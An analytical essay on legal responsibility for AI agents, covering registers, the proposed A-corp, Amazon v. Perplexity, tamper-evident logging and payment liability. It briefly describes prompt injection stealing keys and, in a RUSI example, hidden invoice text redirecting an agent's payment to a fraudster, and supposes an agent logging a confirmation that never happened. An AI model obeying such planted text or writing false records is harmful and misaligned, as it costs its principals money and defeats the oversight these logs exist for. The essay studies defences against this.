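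Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI agent's action and a human "thin" identity, which is all a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs. "Thick" identity would identify separate AI agents with stable goals of their own, so that the law could reward or penalise the software directly.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give the A-corp's master private key to an AI manager, which could then issue signed, limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI agents. A public register would hold the A-corp's public keys and record who owns it, and could also list what each AI agent may do.

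Suppose the manufacturer's sole owner sets up an A-corp to buy parts and tells its AI manager to order no more than 40 pumps. The manager makes a mistake and gives a sub-agent a token for up to 400. The sub-agent orders 400 and shuts down. The supplier can still trace the order:

1. The signature on the order matches the sub-agent's token.
2. The signature on the token matches the A-corp's master key.
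3. The register shows which A-corp uses that key.
4. The ownership record names the human behind the A-corp.

The sub-agent's disappearance makes no difference, because the trail consists of keys and signatures. Nor does the owner's limit of 40, because under the proposal whatever an AI agent does with a valid credential is the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp cannot plead that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. The A-corp therefore owes €360,000. If the token had included that limit, the order would have failed the supplier's check before any pumps shipped.

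### Unsigned acts, empty companies and borrowed names

The trail exists only if someone signed the act. In the story about the home network, the AI agents got in with default passwords. Logging in to a router doesn't require an A-corp's token, so the intrusion would leave no signature to trace. The scheme works much better for contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing credentials, than for break-ins and accidents. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who had no chance to check credentials. They would eventually make registration compulsory, but an operator who wanted to hide an act could still leave it unsigned.

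The supplier's bigger problem is getting paid. If the A-corp holds €50,000, the supplier loses the other €310,000 unless a court lets it pursue the owner. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly because it would give people a reason to register. They rely on courts to hold owners personally liable when an A-corp has too little capital, mixes its assets with the owner's, or serves as a cover for fraud. But a manufacturer that uses an AI agent as a mere tool is already liable for its orders to the full extent of its assets, so an ordinary business creditor could be worse off with an A-corp. The proposal would allow a later switch to unlimited liability. Compulsory insurance would be a smaller change and might be enough.

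A dishonest operator could also set up a hundred A-corps with €1,000 in each and abandon them one by one. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this, but a fee high enough to deter a fraudster would also deter small firms. The registered owner may be someone with no money who was paid for the use of their name. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents will be active anyway, and that registered ones are easier to police than anonymous ones.

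The weakest part of the design is the AI manager's control of the master key, which lets it spend all the A-corp's money, sign any contract and settle its lawsuits. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to guard the key because AI agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and a careless manager would lose both. But that incentive does little to protect against prompt injection, which extracted keys from OpenClaw in minutes. A separate signing component with fixed limits could hold the master key instead, and the supplier could trace orders just as well.

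### The registered agent

Company law has a simpler way to make a business reachable. American states require a company to name a registered agent, a human or another company with a street address in the state. The agent must be available there during business hours to accept legal papers and pass them on, but doesn't run the business or pay its debts. A company without a registered agent risks losing its legal standing, and many states then let claimants deliver the papers to a state official.

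The arrangement can work without revealing who owns the company. Arbel and colleagues point out that in Delaware and Wyoming, the document that creates a limited liability company must give the registered agent's details but need not name the owners. The supplier could sue such a company and collect from its assets without learning who owns it, though the owner's name would become important if the assets ran out.

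A register of AI agents could borrow this rule and require every operator to name someone who will accept legal papers in each country where its AI agents do business. That would also avoid much of the delay in serving foreign operators. In Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Hague Service Convention does not apply when a claimant validly serves a foreign company's representative inside the United States. An operator in China with a registered agent in Delaware would therefore be easier to sue than one with only a known address in Shenzhen.

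### Card networks, self-made identifiers and public registers

Visa and Mastercard already register AI agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a merchant's website, and the merchant checks the signature using a public key fetched from Visa. Mastercard's Agent Pay also requires an agent to register and pass verification before it can pay, and gives it a token to use in place of the card number. The bank that issued the card knows the customer, so a responsible party is usually easy to find, but this link exists only for card purchases.

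Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI*, argue that central registration suits AI agents poorly. People can copy or retire the software in a moment, and it runs on platforms with no shared registrar or mutual trust. They prefer decentralised identifiers, which an operator creates from its own public key without anyone's permission. Anyone who looks up an identifier finds the public key and the agent's contact points.

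Such an identifier shows that the same key holder has come back, but not who that is. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so they add a fingerprint of the model, checks on the AI agent's behaviour, and a signed, time-limited delegation from a human. The fingerprint and behavioural checks are meant to catch an operator who swaps the model after earning a good reputation. Both would be hard to use for a manufacturer that rents a model over the internet, because it never receives the model file and can't compute the fingerprint itself. Only the delegation helps the supplier find someone to sue, and only if a body the supplier trusts has checked the human's identity, which means the system needs a central authority after all.

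| Register | Who checks the entry | Who may look it up | What happens to unregistered AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard | The card network | Merchants and payment companies in the scheme | They cannot use the network's credentials, and each merchant decides whether to serve them |
| Decentralised identifiers | Nobody checks the identifier, though outsiders may vouch for claims attached to it | Anyone | No general penalty, but others may refuse to deal with them |
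| The proposed A-corp register | The state or an authority it designates | Anyone dealing with the A-corp can check its keys and permissions | Exclusion from mainstream finance, and possibly shared liability for businesses that fail to check |

A qualified seal certificate already provides much of what is needed to link an AI agent to a European company, because a supervised provider has checked the company's identity. The certificate does not include an identification number for each AI agent or an address for serving legal papers, but adding them would be far easier than creating a new type of legal entity.

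### Amazon v. Perplexity

A register achieves little if AI agents can deal with businesses without identifying themselves. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is an important American case on how far a website can control AI agents, but it has not resolved whether agents must disclose what they are.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts, but Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that temporary stays prevented the order from taking effect.

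The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, while the user's own browser contacts Amazon. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took that word to mean a person. They considered the assistant a tool, so in their view the user had accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

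The ruling is narrow. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open other claims, including tort claims. A court might rule differently on an AI agent that runs in a data centre and contacts Amazon directly. The decision does not give AI agents a general right to hide that they are AI agents, and Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service.

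On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, telling users that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied on a description of Comet's design, so an error in that description could reopen the question.

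Amazon usually knows whose account an order comes from, so it can find the responsible party without an AI agent's name. It wants to know whether software is shopping, and whose software it is. That would help it investigate a stolen login, but would also make it easier to turn away AI agents that compete with its own recommendations. Amazon has complained that such agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. The pump supplier needs to know which company has to pay, but may not care whether a human or software wrote the order. A disclosure rule should treat who is responsible for an order and whether software placed it as separate pieces of information, because a website may have a good reason to ask for one and not the other.

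### Traceability and anonymity

If every AI agent had to name its owner to every website, the supplier could easily find the manufacturer, but websites could also track people. Someone might use the same AI agent to order spare parts, read about an illness and contact a trade union. If the agent used one permanent identifier, anyone who compared the three websites' records could link them to the same person. Using a different identifier for each website would prevent this, and the owner could still be held responsible if a trusted body could link the identifiers to them when a court required it.

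American law also protects anonymous speech. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. A law requiring an AI agent to display its owner's name on a political comment would probably face a challenge under that decision, at least where a human had chosen the message. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed in the Amazon case, urging the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

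Arbel and colleagues compare their solution to a card payment. The merchant sees that the card is valid, and the bank keeps the cardholder's name private unless legal process compels disclosure. This is a sensible model, but it fits poorly with their plan to record changes of ownership publicly. If anyone can search the register for an owner's name, the merchant can find it without a court order. To stay private, the names would have to go in a closed part of the register.

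Courts already have tests for deciding when to reveal the names of anonymous internet users. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company to try to notify its anonymous critics and to produce evidence supporting its claim before it could learn who they were. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. A supplier with a signed order and an unpaid invoice should pass such a test easily, but a company that only disliked an AI agent's review of its products should fail it.

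A narrower duty to register could cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, an option Arbel and colleagues mention. For the disputes considered here, limiting the duty by type of act seems better than limiting it by industry. An AI agent that makes contracts or moves money should carry a credential that a court can trace, while one that only reads or publishes should not need one. Some agents will do both, such as one that buys a political advertisement. The seller could then check that the credential is valid and leave the buyer's name sealed unless the bill goes unpaid, though election law may require disclosure anyway.

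## Records of what an AI agent did

Once the supplier knows which company to pursue, the dispute is about what happened inside that company's systems. The order shows what the AI agent sent, but not what limit the agent had at the time, what it had read, or whether a manager had approved the purchase. Most of the evidence of those facts is in the manufacturer's log, which the manufacturer's own staff can edit.

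Racioppi calls ordinary application logs nearly worthless in a dispute because they are unsigned, incomplete and easy to change. That is probably too harsh, since businesses routinely use ordinary records as evidence. But if only one side could have edited a log, the other side has reason to distrust it.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each entry includes a hash of its own text combined with the previous entry's hash, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.

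In a simplified version, each link is the remainder when three times the previous link, plus the number in the new entry, is divided by 101. The first entry uses 0 as the previous link. Suppose the manufacturer had really set the limit at 400.

| Entry | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At 9:00, limit set to 400 pumps | 0 × 3 + 400 = 400 | 97 |
| 2. At 10:02, order for 400 pumps | 97 × 3 + 400 = 691 | 85 |
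| 3. At 10:05, supplier accepts at €900 each | 85 × 3 + 900 = 1,155 | 44 |

After the dispute starts, someone at the manufacturer changes the limit in entry 1 to 40. Anyone who recalculates the first link now gets 40, but the log records 97, so the check fails at entry 1. If the forger also changes that link to 40, the check fails at entry 2, where the calculation gives 15 and the log records 85.

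The forger can go on to rewrite all three links as 40, 15 and 36, and every check then passes. The forgery can then be detected only if someone outside the manufacturer's control has a record that the last link was originally 44.

(The toy hash is also far too weak, because a limit of 501 would give 97 too. Real chains use much stronger functions, such as SHA-256.)

### Giving the last link to an outsider

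The simplest protection for a record is an outside timestamp. In Mandato, Racioppi's design, the proxy that checks orders against a mandate also logs every decision, including refusals, with the mandate version and the result of each rule. If a manager later approves an order that the proxy refused, the approval becomes a new entry and the refusal stays in the log. At intervals the proxy calculates a single value, called a checkpoint, from a batch of entries and obtains a timestamp for it. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps, so the checkpoints would carry a presumption under EU law that their time is accurate and their data is intact.

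Each checkpoint is a Merkle root. To calculate one for eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then one. To prove that the pump order is among the eight, the manufacturer supplies the order and three hashes, from which anyone can recalculate the root. For a batch of a million entries, the proof takes about 20 hashes. A judge can therefore check one order without seeing the manufacturer's other purchases.

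The manufacturer could keep two logs, one with a limit of 40 and one with a limit of 400, timestamp both, and later produce whichever suits it. Timestamps don't prevent this, so an outsider has to compare each new checkpoint with the previous one.

A transparency service can do this by keeping a register to which companies submit signed statements. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes one such design, SCITT, developed mainly for software supply chains. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published the document in June 2026. The service checks the signature on each statement, adds the statement to the register and returns a signed receipt that anyone can verify offline. Nobody may delete or reorder registered statements, and everyone with access must see the same sequence. The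 manufacturer therefore can't use one register to show different histories to the supplier and to an auditor.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a cheaper arrangement in which the company keeps its log and sends only checkpoints to independent witnesses. Each witness refuses any checkpoint that doesn't extend the last one it accepted, so it would refuse a checkpoint from a second version of the log. But Mih concedes that the company could keep a separate log that no witness knows about.

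### Unchanged, complete and true

An unchanged log can still be incomplete or wrong:

| Property | Question about the log | Best evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Did anyone change an entry? | A hash chain with outside checkpoints | Someone changed it before the first checkpoint |
| Completeness | Did anyone leave something out? | A second record kept by another party | The AI agent acted by a route that neither record covers |
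| Truth | Was the entry right when the software made it? | Confirmation from the other side, or a delivery note | Both sides relied on the same mistake |

Numbered entries reveal a deletion from the middle of a log, but a log cut off after entry 2 still passes every internal check, and an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. For that reason, a draft on data disclosure hosted by the IETF requires a second account from a different party. In the pump case, the supplier has its own copy of the order, so the manufacturer gains little by deleting its own. But the supplier has no copy of the agent's instructions or its limit, so the manufacturer could leave those out without being contradicted.

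An AI agent may also log events that never happened. Suppose the purchasing agent writes "manager confirmed by phone" when nobody called. A hash chain would preserve that false statement unchanged. The record of a confirmation should come from the telephone or approval system, with the agent's own account kept separately as a record of what it wrote.

### The hour before the next checkpoint

Suppose the supplier also uses an AI agent, which notes at 10:03 that the order for 400 pumps is probably a mistake. That note could help the manufacturer show that the supplier should have known about the mistake. The supplier timestamps its log every hour. At 10:40 an employee reads the note, deletes it and recalculates the later links. The 11:00 checkpoint covers the edited log, so every later check succeeds despite the deletion.

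Racioppi acknowledges this weakness in Mandato and suggests shortening the intervals or having another party co-sign. The table shows what each option would involve for a company whose AI agents create 10,000 entries a day.

| Method | Outside contacts per day | Time in which someone could drop an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly checkpoints | 24 | Up to an hour |
| Checkpoints every minute | 1,440 | Up to a minute |
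| Checkpoints every second | 86,400 | Up to a second |
| An outside co-signature on each entry before the action | 10,000 | None after the co-signer receives the entry |

Any delay in reaching the witness adds to these times. At this volume, one-second checkpoints need more outside contacts than co-signing every entry, so there is little reason to choose them. If each co-signature takes 50 milliseconds, the AI agents wait about eight minutes a day in total. Dependence on the co-signer is a bigger problem than the wait, because during an outage the company must either stop its agents or let them act without co-signatures.

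Mih doubts that companies producing thousands of records a day will accept the cost and delay of registering each one. Mih may be right about routine file searches, but a short delay is reasonable for a €360,000 order. A company could co-sign orders, payments and warnings, and use checkpoints for everything else. It should also announce its checkpoint interval in advance, as Mih requires, so that witnesses notice a missing checkpoint.

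### Agent nonrepudiation

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) mainly argues that researchers should provide signed records that tie their published numbers to a real computation. It also extends the idea to AI agents and defines "agent nonrepudiation".

The definition starts with a list of actions that the log must cover, such as tool calls, file changes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For every listed action that takes place, the log must contain an entry that fixes:

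- which AI agent performed it;
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time;
- its position in the order of events.

After the session, nobody may be able to deny or change any of these records without a verifier rejecting the log and locating the altered entry. This includes the AI agent and the company that runs it.

The software must also commit each log entry before the action takes effect. Telling an AI agent to keep its own log does not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip an entry. The protection covers only the actions on the list, so an order sent by email leaves no entry if the list omits email.

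The guarantee covers what the software logged at the time, not whether the model would do the same again. Language models often choose among likely next words at random, and small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can also change the output. Suppose the manufacturer runs its AI agent ten more times on the logged prompt and gets an order for 40 each time. The reruns would not change the fact that the agent originally ordered 400, but they could help answer other questions, such as whether the manufacturer could reasonably have expected the error.

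Keita and Homan have built the idea into K-Veritas, their recording software. An outside service signs the start of the log and its final link, and sees only hashes. They acknowledge that such software cannot protect against someone who controls the operating system, and they plan to add hardware-based protection. This weakness matters more for a company's AI agent than the definition suggests, because the manufacturer normally controls the computer on which its agent runs.

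### The SCITT draft for AI agents

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes a standard record for each "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of the following:

- transfers value;
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation;
- accesses or sends regulated data;
- produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests;
- makes a change in an outside system that is hard to undo.

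The pump order would qualify because it may create a contract. In the April 2026 version, the manufacturer signs a record of the order and sends it to an independent custodian, which runs the transparency service and issues a receipt. The supplier, an insurer or a regulator can later make four checks:

1. The record matches its hash.
2. The link matches the record's hash, the previous link, the time and the AI agent's identifier.
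3. The manufacturer's signature is valid.
4. The record's number is exactly one higher than the previous record's.

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but a dishonest operator can still pass all four. If the manufacturer drops a record before numbering it, no gap appears in the sequence. The custodian must reject a record captured more than five minutes before submission, but the capture time comes from the manufacturer's system, which could enter a later time than the true one.

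The record must include the operator, the model version, the tool calls, and hashes of the input and the result. The principal, the chain of delegated authority and any limits on price or products are optional. The pump dispute depends on these optional fields, so a supplier should ask for them in the contract.

Emirdag states that the protection disappears if the operator is also the custodian, and that an operator and a separate custodian could fabricate evidence together. The custodian must have no financial interest in the AI agent's behaviour, but the operator would presumably pay the custodian's fees, as companies pay their auditors. Registering the records with more than one service would reduce the risk.

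The proposal is still an individual draft with no formal standing. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a revised version dated 12 October 2026, which the working group has not adopted, and more than a dozen other drafts about AI agents. One of these, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), proposes a competing record format. Companies that adopt a format now may have to change it later.

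### Article 12 of the AI Act

EU law will require some logging whether or not these drafts succeed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation in use. For remote biometric identification systems, the logs must include specific details, such as when each use started and ended and who verified the results.

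Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that the requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I. An AI agent that buys pumps is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 would not help this supplier.

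Even where Article 12 applies, its text does not mention hash chains, signatures or outside custodians. Emirdag summarises it as requiring "tamper-resistant logging", and Racioppi treats provable completeness and integrity as its decisive requirements. Both readings go beyond its words. Such features may be a good way to comply, but a company could argue that an ordinary automatic log is enough.

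The retention period may also be too short for a contract dispute. *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP, gives a minimum of six months for organisations that use high-risk systems.

### What to keep and what to hide

A log that could settle the pump dispute would contain a good deal that the manufacturer has reason to keep private:

| What to keep | How it helps in the dispute | Why the manufacturer may hold it back |
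|---|---|---|
| Instructions and prompts | They show the limit and what the manufacturer asked for | They may reveal its highest acceptable price or contain employees' details |
| Material the AI agent read | It may contain an attacker's instruction | It may include other companies' confidential documents |
| Tool calls with exact values | They show whether the agent entered 40 or 400 | They may reveal other purchases |
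| Model version and settings | They show whether an update came before the error | They may reveal how the company built its system |
| The model's written reasoning | It may suggest why the agent chose 400 | It may contain confidential data, and may not give the real cause |

Data protection law also complicates record-keeping. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data a company may keep and sometimes lets people demand its erasure, but a tamper-evident log is designed so that nobody can remove entries. The usual compromise is to put only hashes in the log and store the text elsewhere. Mih's design lets a company erase the text without breaking the chain. But nobody can recover a deleted prompt from the remaining hash, so the company should set the retention period with possible lawsuits in mind.

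Hashes don't always hide the original either. In Emirdag's design, the operator removes sensitive values before signing and keeps a hash of each one. If the hidden value is a quantity between 1 and 1,000, anyone with the hash can find it by trying all 1,000 possibilities. Adding a secret random value before hashing, as AP2 does in its mandates, prevents this. A competitor could also infer from the timing and number of records that the manufacturer is buying more. Mih's checkpoints expose only the size of the log and how often it grows, and a company can add dummy entries to disguise the size.

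In a dispute, the manufacturer can disclose selected entries with Merkle proofs and withhold the rest. If it discloses entries 1, 2 and 7, the supplier knows that entries 3 to 6 exist and can ask a judge to inspect them privately.

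## Disputing the record

Even if the supplier has an order with a valid seal, a delivery record, and logs that pass every check, the manufacturer can still contest the €360,000, because a valid signature contradicts only one of the usual defences.

| Defence | The manufacturer's account of the order for 400 | Does a valid signature contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Someone altered the text or made up the signature | Yes, unless the signing software failed |
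| Stolen key | A thief signed with the manufacturer's key | No |
| Lack of authority | The AI agent signed, but could buy only 40 | No |
| Mistake | The AI agent got the number wrong, and the supplier should have noticed | No |
| Fraud | The supplier lied about the pumps | No |
| Manipulation | Someone planted instructions that the AI agent followed | No |

A party can dispute a delivery receipt on similar grounds, for example by claiming that an impostor opened the account or that the provider's clock was wrong. The outcome then depends on the provider's records.

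### Should the signer have to disprove a signature?

McCullagh and Caelli based their case against technical non-repudiation on these defences. At common law, people may always repudiate a signature on paper, either because it is forged or because it is genuine but was obtained improperly, for instance by fraud. Several technical definitions excluded these grounds. One describes authentication that nobody can later refute. Under another, which an Australian government expert group adopted in 1998, cryptography "prevents" a person from denying an act.

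The standard format for certificates reserved a single bit for keys used in non-repudiation. McCullagh and Caelli doubted that one bit could settle who had signed, and Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) cited the same bit as an example of designers going too far. The legal objection is that engineers who adopt such a definition also adopt a rule about proof, under which the key's owner either must disprove the signature or may not deny it at all.

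Some people who distrusted the term "non-repudiation" did not accept the proposed remedy of signing only on trusted computers. *Re: Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, objected that paper had never been a gold standard and that the only trusted computers might be those "turned off and buried underground". In another message to the list, Arnold Reinhold wanted to retire the term. Reinhold accepted that digital signatures make forgery much harder, but thought this should never be a pretext for changing the burden of proof.

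Sellers still have a good reason to want the burden changed, because they can't inspect a stranger's computers. If a bare denial were enough, a buyer could order 400 pumps, wait to see whether the price fell, and blame a thief if it did. A presumption takes away that option and gives the owner of a key a reason to guard it.

The presumption is much harsher on a person whose phone signs through software that an outside company controls than on a company that has its own logs. Its effect also depends heavily on how much evidence it takes to rebut it, which varies between legal systems.

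### How much doubt is enough

Under eIDAS, a manufacturer that blames a thief for an order bearing its qualified seal has to prove that the order came from somewhere else, not just that a theft was possible.

German law makes it easier for signers to dispute a document. Section 371a of the Code of Civil Procedure covers private electronic documents with a qualified signature. A successful check of the signature creates an appearance that the document is genuine, but the signer can dispel it without proving the theft, by showing facts that raise serious doubt about whether they made the statement. A general warning about hackers would not be enough, but a record showing that someone used the key from a country where the company has no staff might be. If the signer succeeds, the other side has to prove the signature genuine without relying on the rule. The rule covers only signatures, so the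 stricter eIDAS presumption would apply to an order under the manufacturer's seal.

Payment law starts from the opposite end and puts the burden on the bank:

| Rule | What the party relying on the record must prove | What the other side must show | Who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption, as with an advanced seal | The order came from the manufacturer | Nothing, though it can cast doubt | The supplier |
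| eIDAS, qualified seal | The seal is valid and qualified | The order did not come from the manufacturer, or someone changed it | The manufacturer |
| Section 371a, qualified signature | The signature passes the official check | Facts that raise serious doubt | The supplier, once such facts are proved |
| EU payment law | The bank authenticated and recorded the payment correctly, and the customer authorised it | Nothing beyond denying that they authorised it | The bank |

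### Payments that an AI agent makes

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, still governs these disputes. Under Article 72, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical breakdown. Even then, the recorded use of a card or login is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A company can waive this protection in its contract with the bank, but a consumer can't.

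The rule matters more when an AI agent holds its owner's credentials. Every payment the agent makes with them looks genuine, so the bank's authentication record can't distinguish a payment the owner wanted from one the agent should not have made. The law firm Ashurst explains that under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

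Pinsent Masons, another law firm, suggests that a court or regulator first ask what the user allowed, such as a budget of £100, and then whether each payment stayed within it. That is sensible, but banks often lack the evidence for the first step. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that six banks have called for an auditable record of the customer's instructions to accompany each purchase. A signed mandate could serve as that record.

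A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2. A European Parliament committee approved the negotiated deal by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. The PSR was not yet law on 2 November, when Berryman noted that Parliament's second reading, signature and publication were still to come (*Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The companion directive gives member states 21 months to adapt (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), so PSD2 will probably matter for some time yet.

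Better Regulation's *Article 55 Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions* (2023) reproduces the European Commission's original proposal, under which the bank must prove that the payment was "authorised" rather than "authenticated", the word used in PSD2. The change could be significant because a bank can prove authentication from its own records, but to prove authorisation it may need the instructions that the customer gave the AI agent.

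The PSR also keeps the main rule on losses, according to Zammit and Savona in a guide for the legal publisher Chambers. The payer's provider generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the payer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank whose terms forbid customers to share their login might argue that a customer who gave it to an AI agent was grossly negligent. The bank would find it hard to maintain that argument if it also advertised shopping by AI agents.

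The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026 also requires the recipient's bank to send money back if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". The bank has the burden of proving that it complied. If it didn't comply, the payer bears no loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. But an unusual payment order is not by itself a reason to suspect fraud, so a bank could not stop the manufacturer's €360,000 payment just because it was ten times the normal amount.

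Merchants can't avoid the customer's security check by treating an AI agent's purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, interprets the Council's text to mean that the exemption for MITs depends on who triggered the payment. When a customer tells an AI agent to buy something, the customer has triggered the payment. The exemption can still apply if the customer gives a standing mandate to the merchant itself.

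A refund from the bank doesn't cancel the sale. If the manufacturer's AI agent pays for 400 pumps and the bank reverses the payment, the supplier can still sue for the price under contract law.

### British and American payment rules

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, describes a hypothetical case that British rules handle badly. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

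The owner has two possible routes to a refund. Banks must repay unauthorised payments, but British law allows consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, banks must also reimburse small businesses and consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money. That scheme applies when a fraudster deceives "a consumer", and the rules don't address cases where the fraudster deceives only software, so the owner could fail on both routes.

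The better reading is that permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts does not cover paying a stranger's account. The answer would be less clear if the owner had let the agent choose whom to pay. Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who is liable when an AI agent exceeds a spending limit. The British government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability still work for such payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026). The financial regulator plans a framework covering delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

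In the United States, Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and federal law makes the bank prove that a transfer was authorised. A transfer is unauthorised if another person starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" a card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who has the consumer's card and spends more than agreed. The consumer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank to stop that person's transfers.

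Giving an AI agent one's bank login looks a lot like furnishing access, although the regulation defines a person as a human or an organisation, so the software itself doesn't fit. There are two ways to deal with this:

- The AI agent is a tool, in which case the consumer started the transfer and it was not unauthorised.
- The company that runs the AI agent is the person who received the login, in which case the exception applies.

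Either way, a consumer whose AI agent simply overspends probably bears the loss. A consumer whose agent has been attacked has a better case. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or code through fraud or robbery, and this should cover a thief who uses prompt injection to extract a login. If the attacker instead makes the agent itself send the money, the bank will say that the consumer's own tool started the transfer. The consumer can answer that the attacker used that tool to start it, without authority and for the attacker's own benefit. The consumer seems to have the stronger argument, but the regulation doesn't address the point.

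Regulation E doesn't protect companies. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, an American company can be liable for a payment it never authorised if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The company can avoid liability by proving that the payment came neither through anyone it had entrusted with payments nor through a breach of its own systems. That defence would normally fail if a thief stole the login from the company's AI agent.

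### The Post Office and its computer

The British Post Office used accounts from a computer system called Horizon to prosecute subpostmasters, the people who ran its local branches. The accounts showed money missing, but in many cases the software was wrong and there had been no theft.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its evidence. When the Law Commission consulted on changing this rule in 1995, the Post Office called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", Computer Weekly reports. The commission recommended repeal in 1997. According to the Law Gazette, Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly replaced the rule.

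Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. That is more than 50 a year, compared with about eight a year over the previous 11 years. An Act of Parliament quashed convictions in bulk on 24 May 2024.

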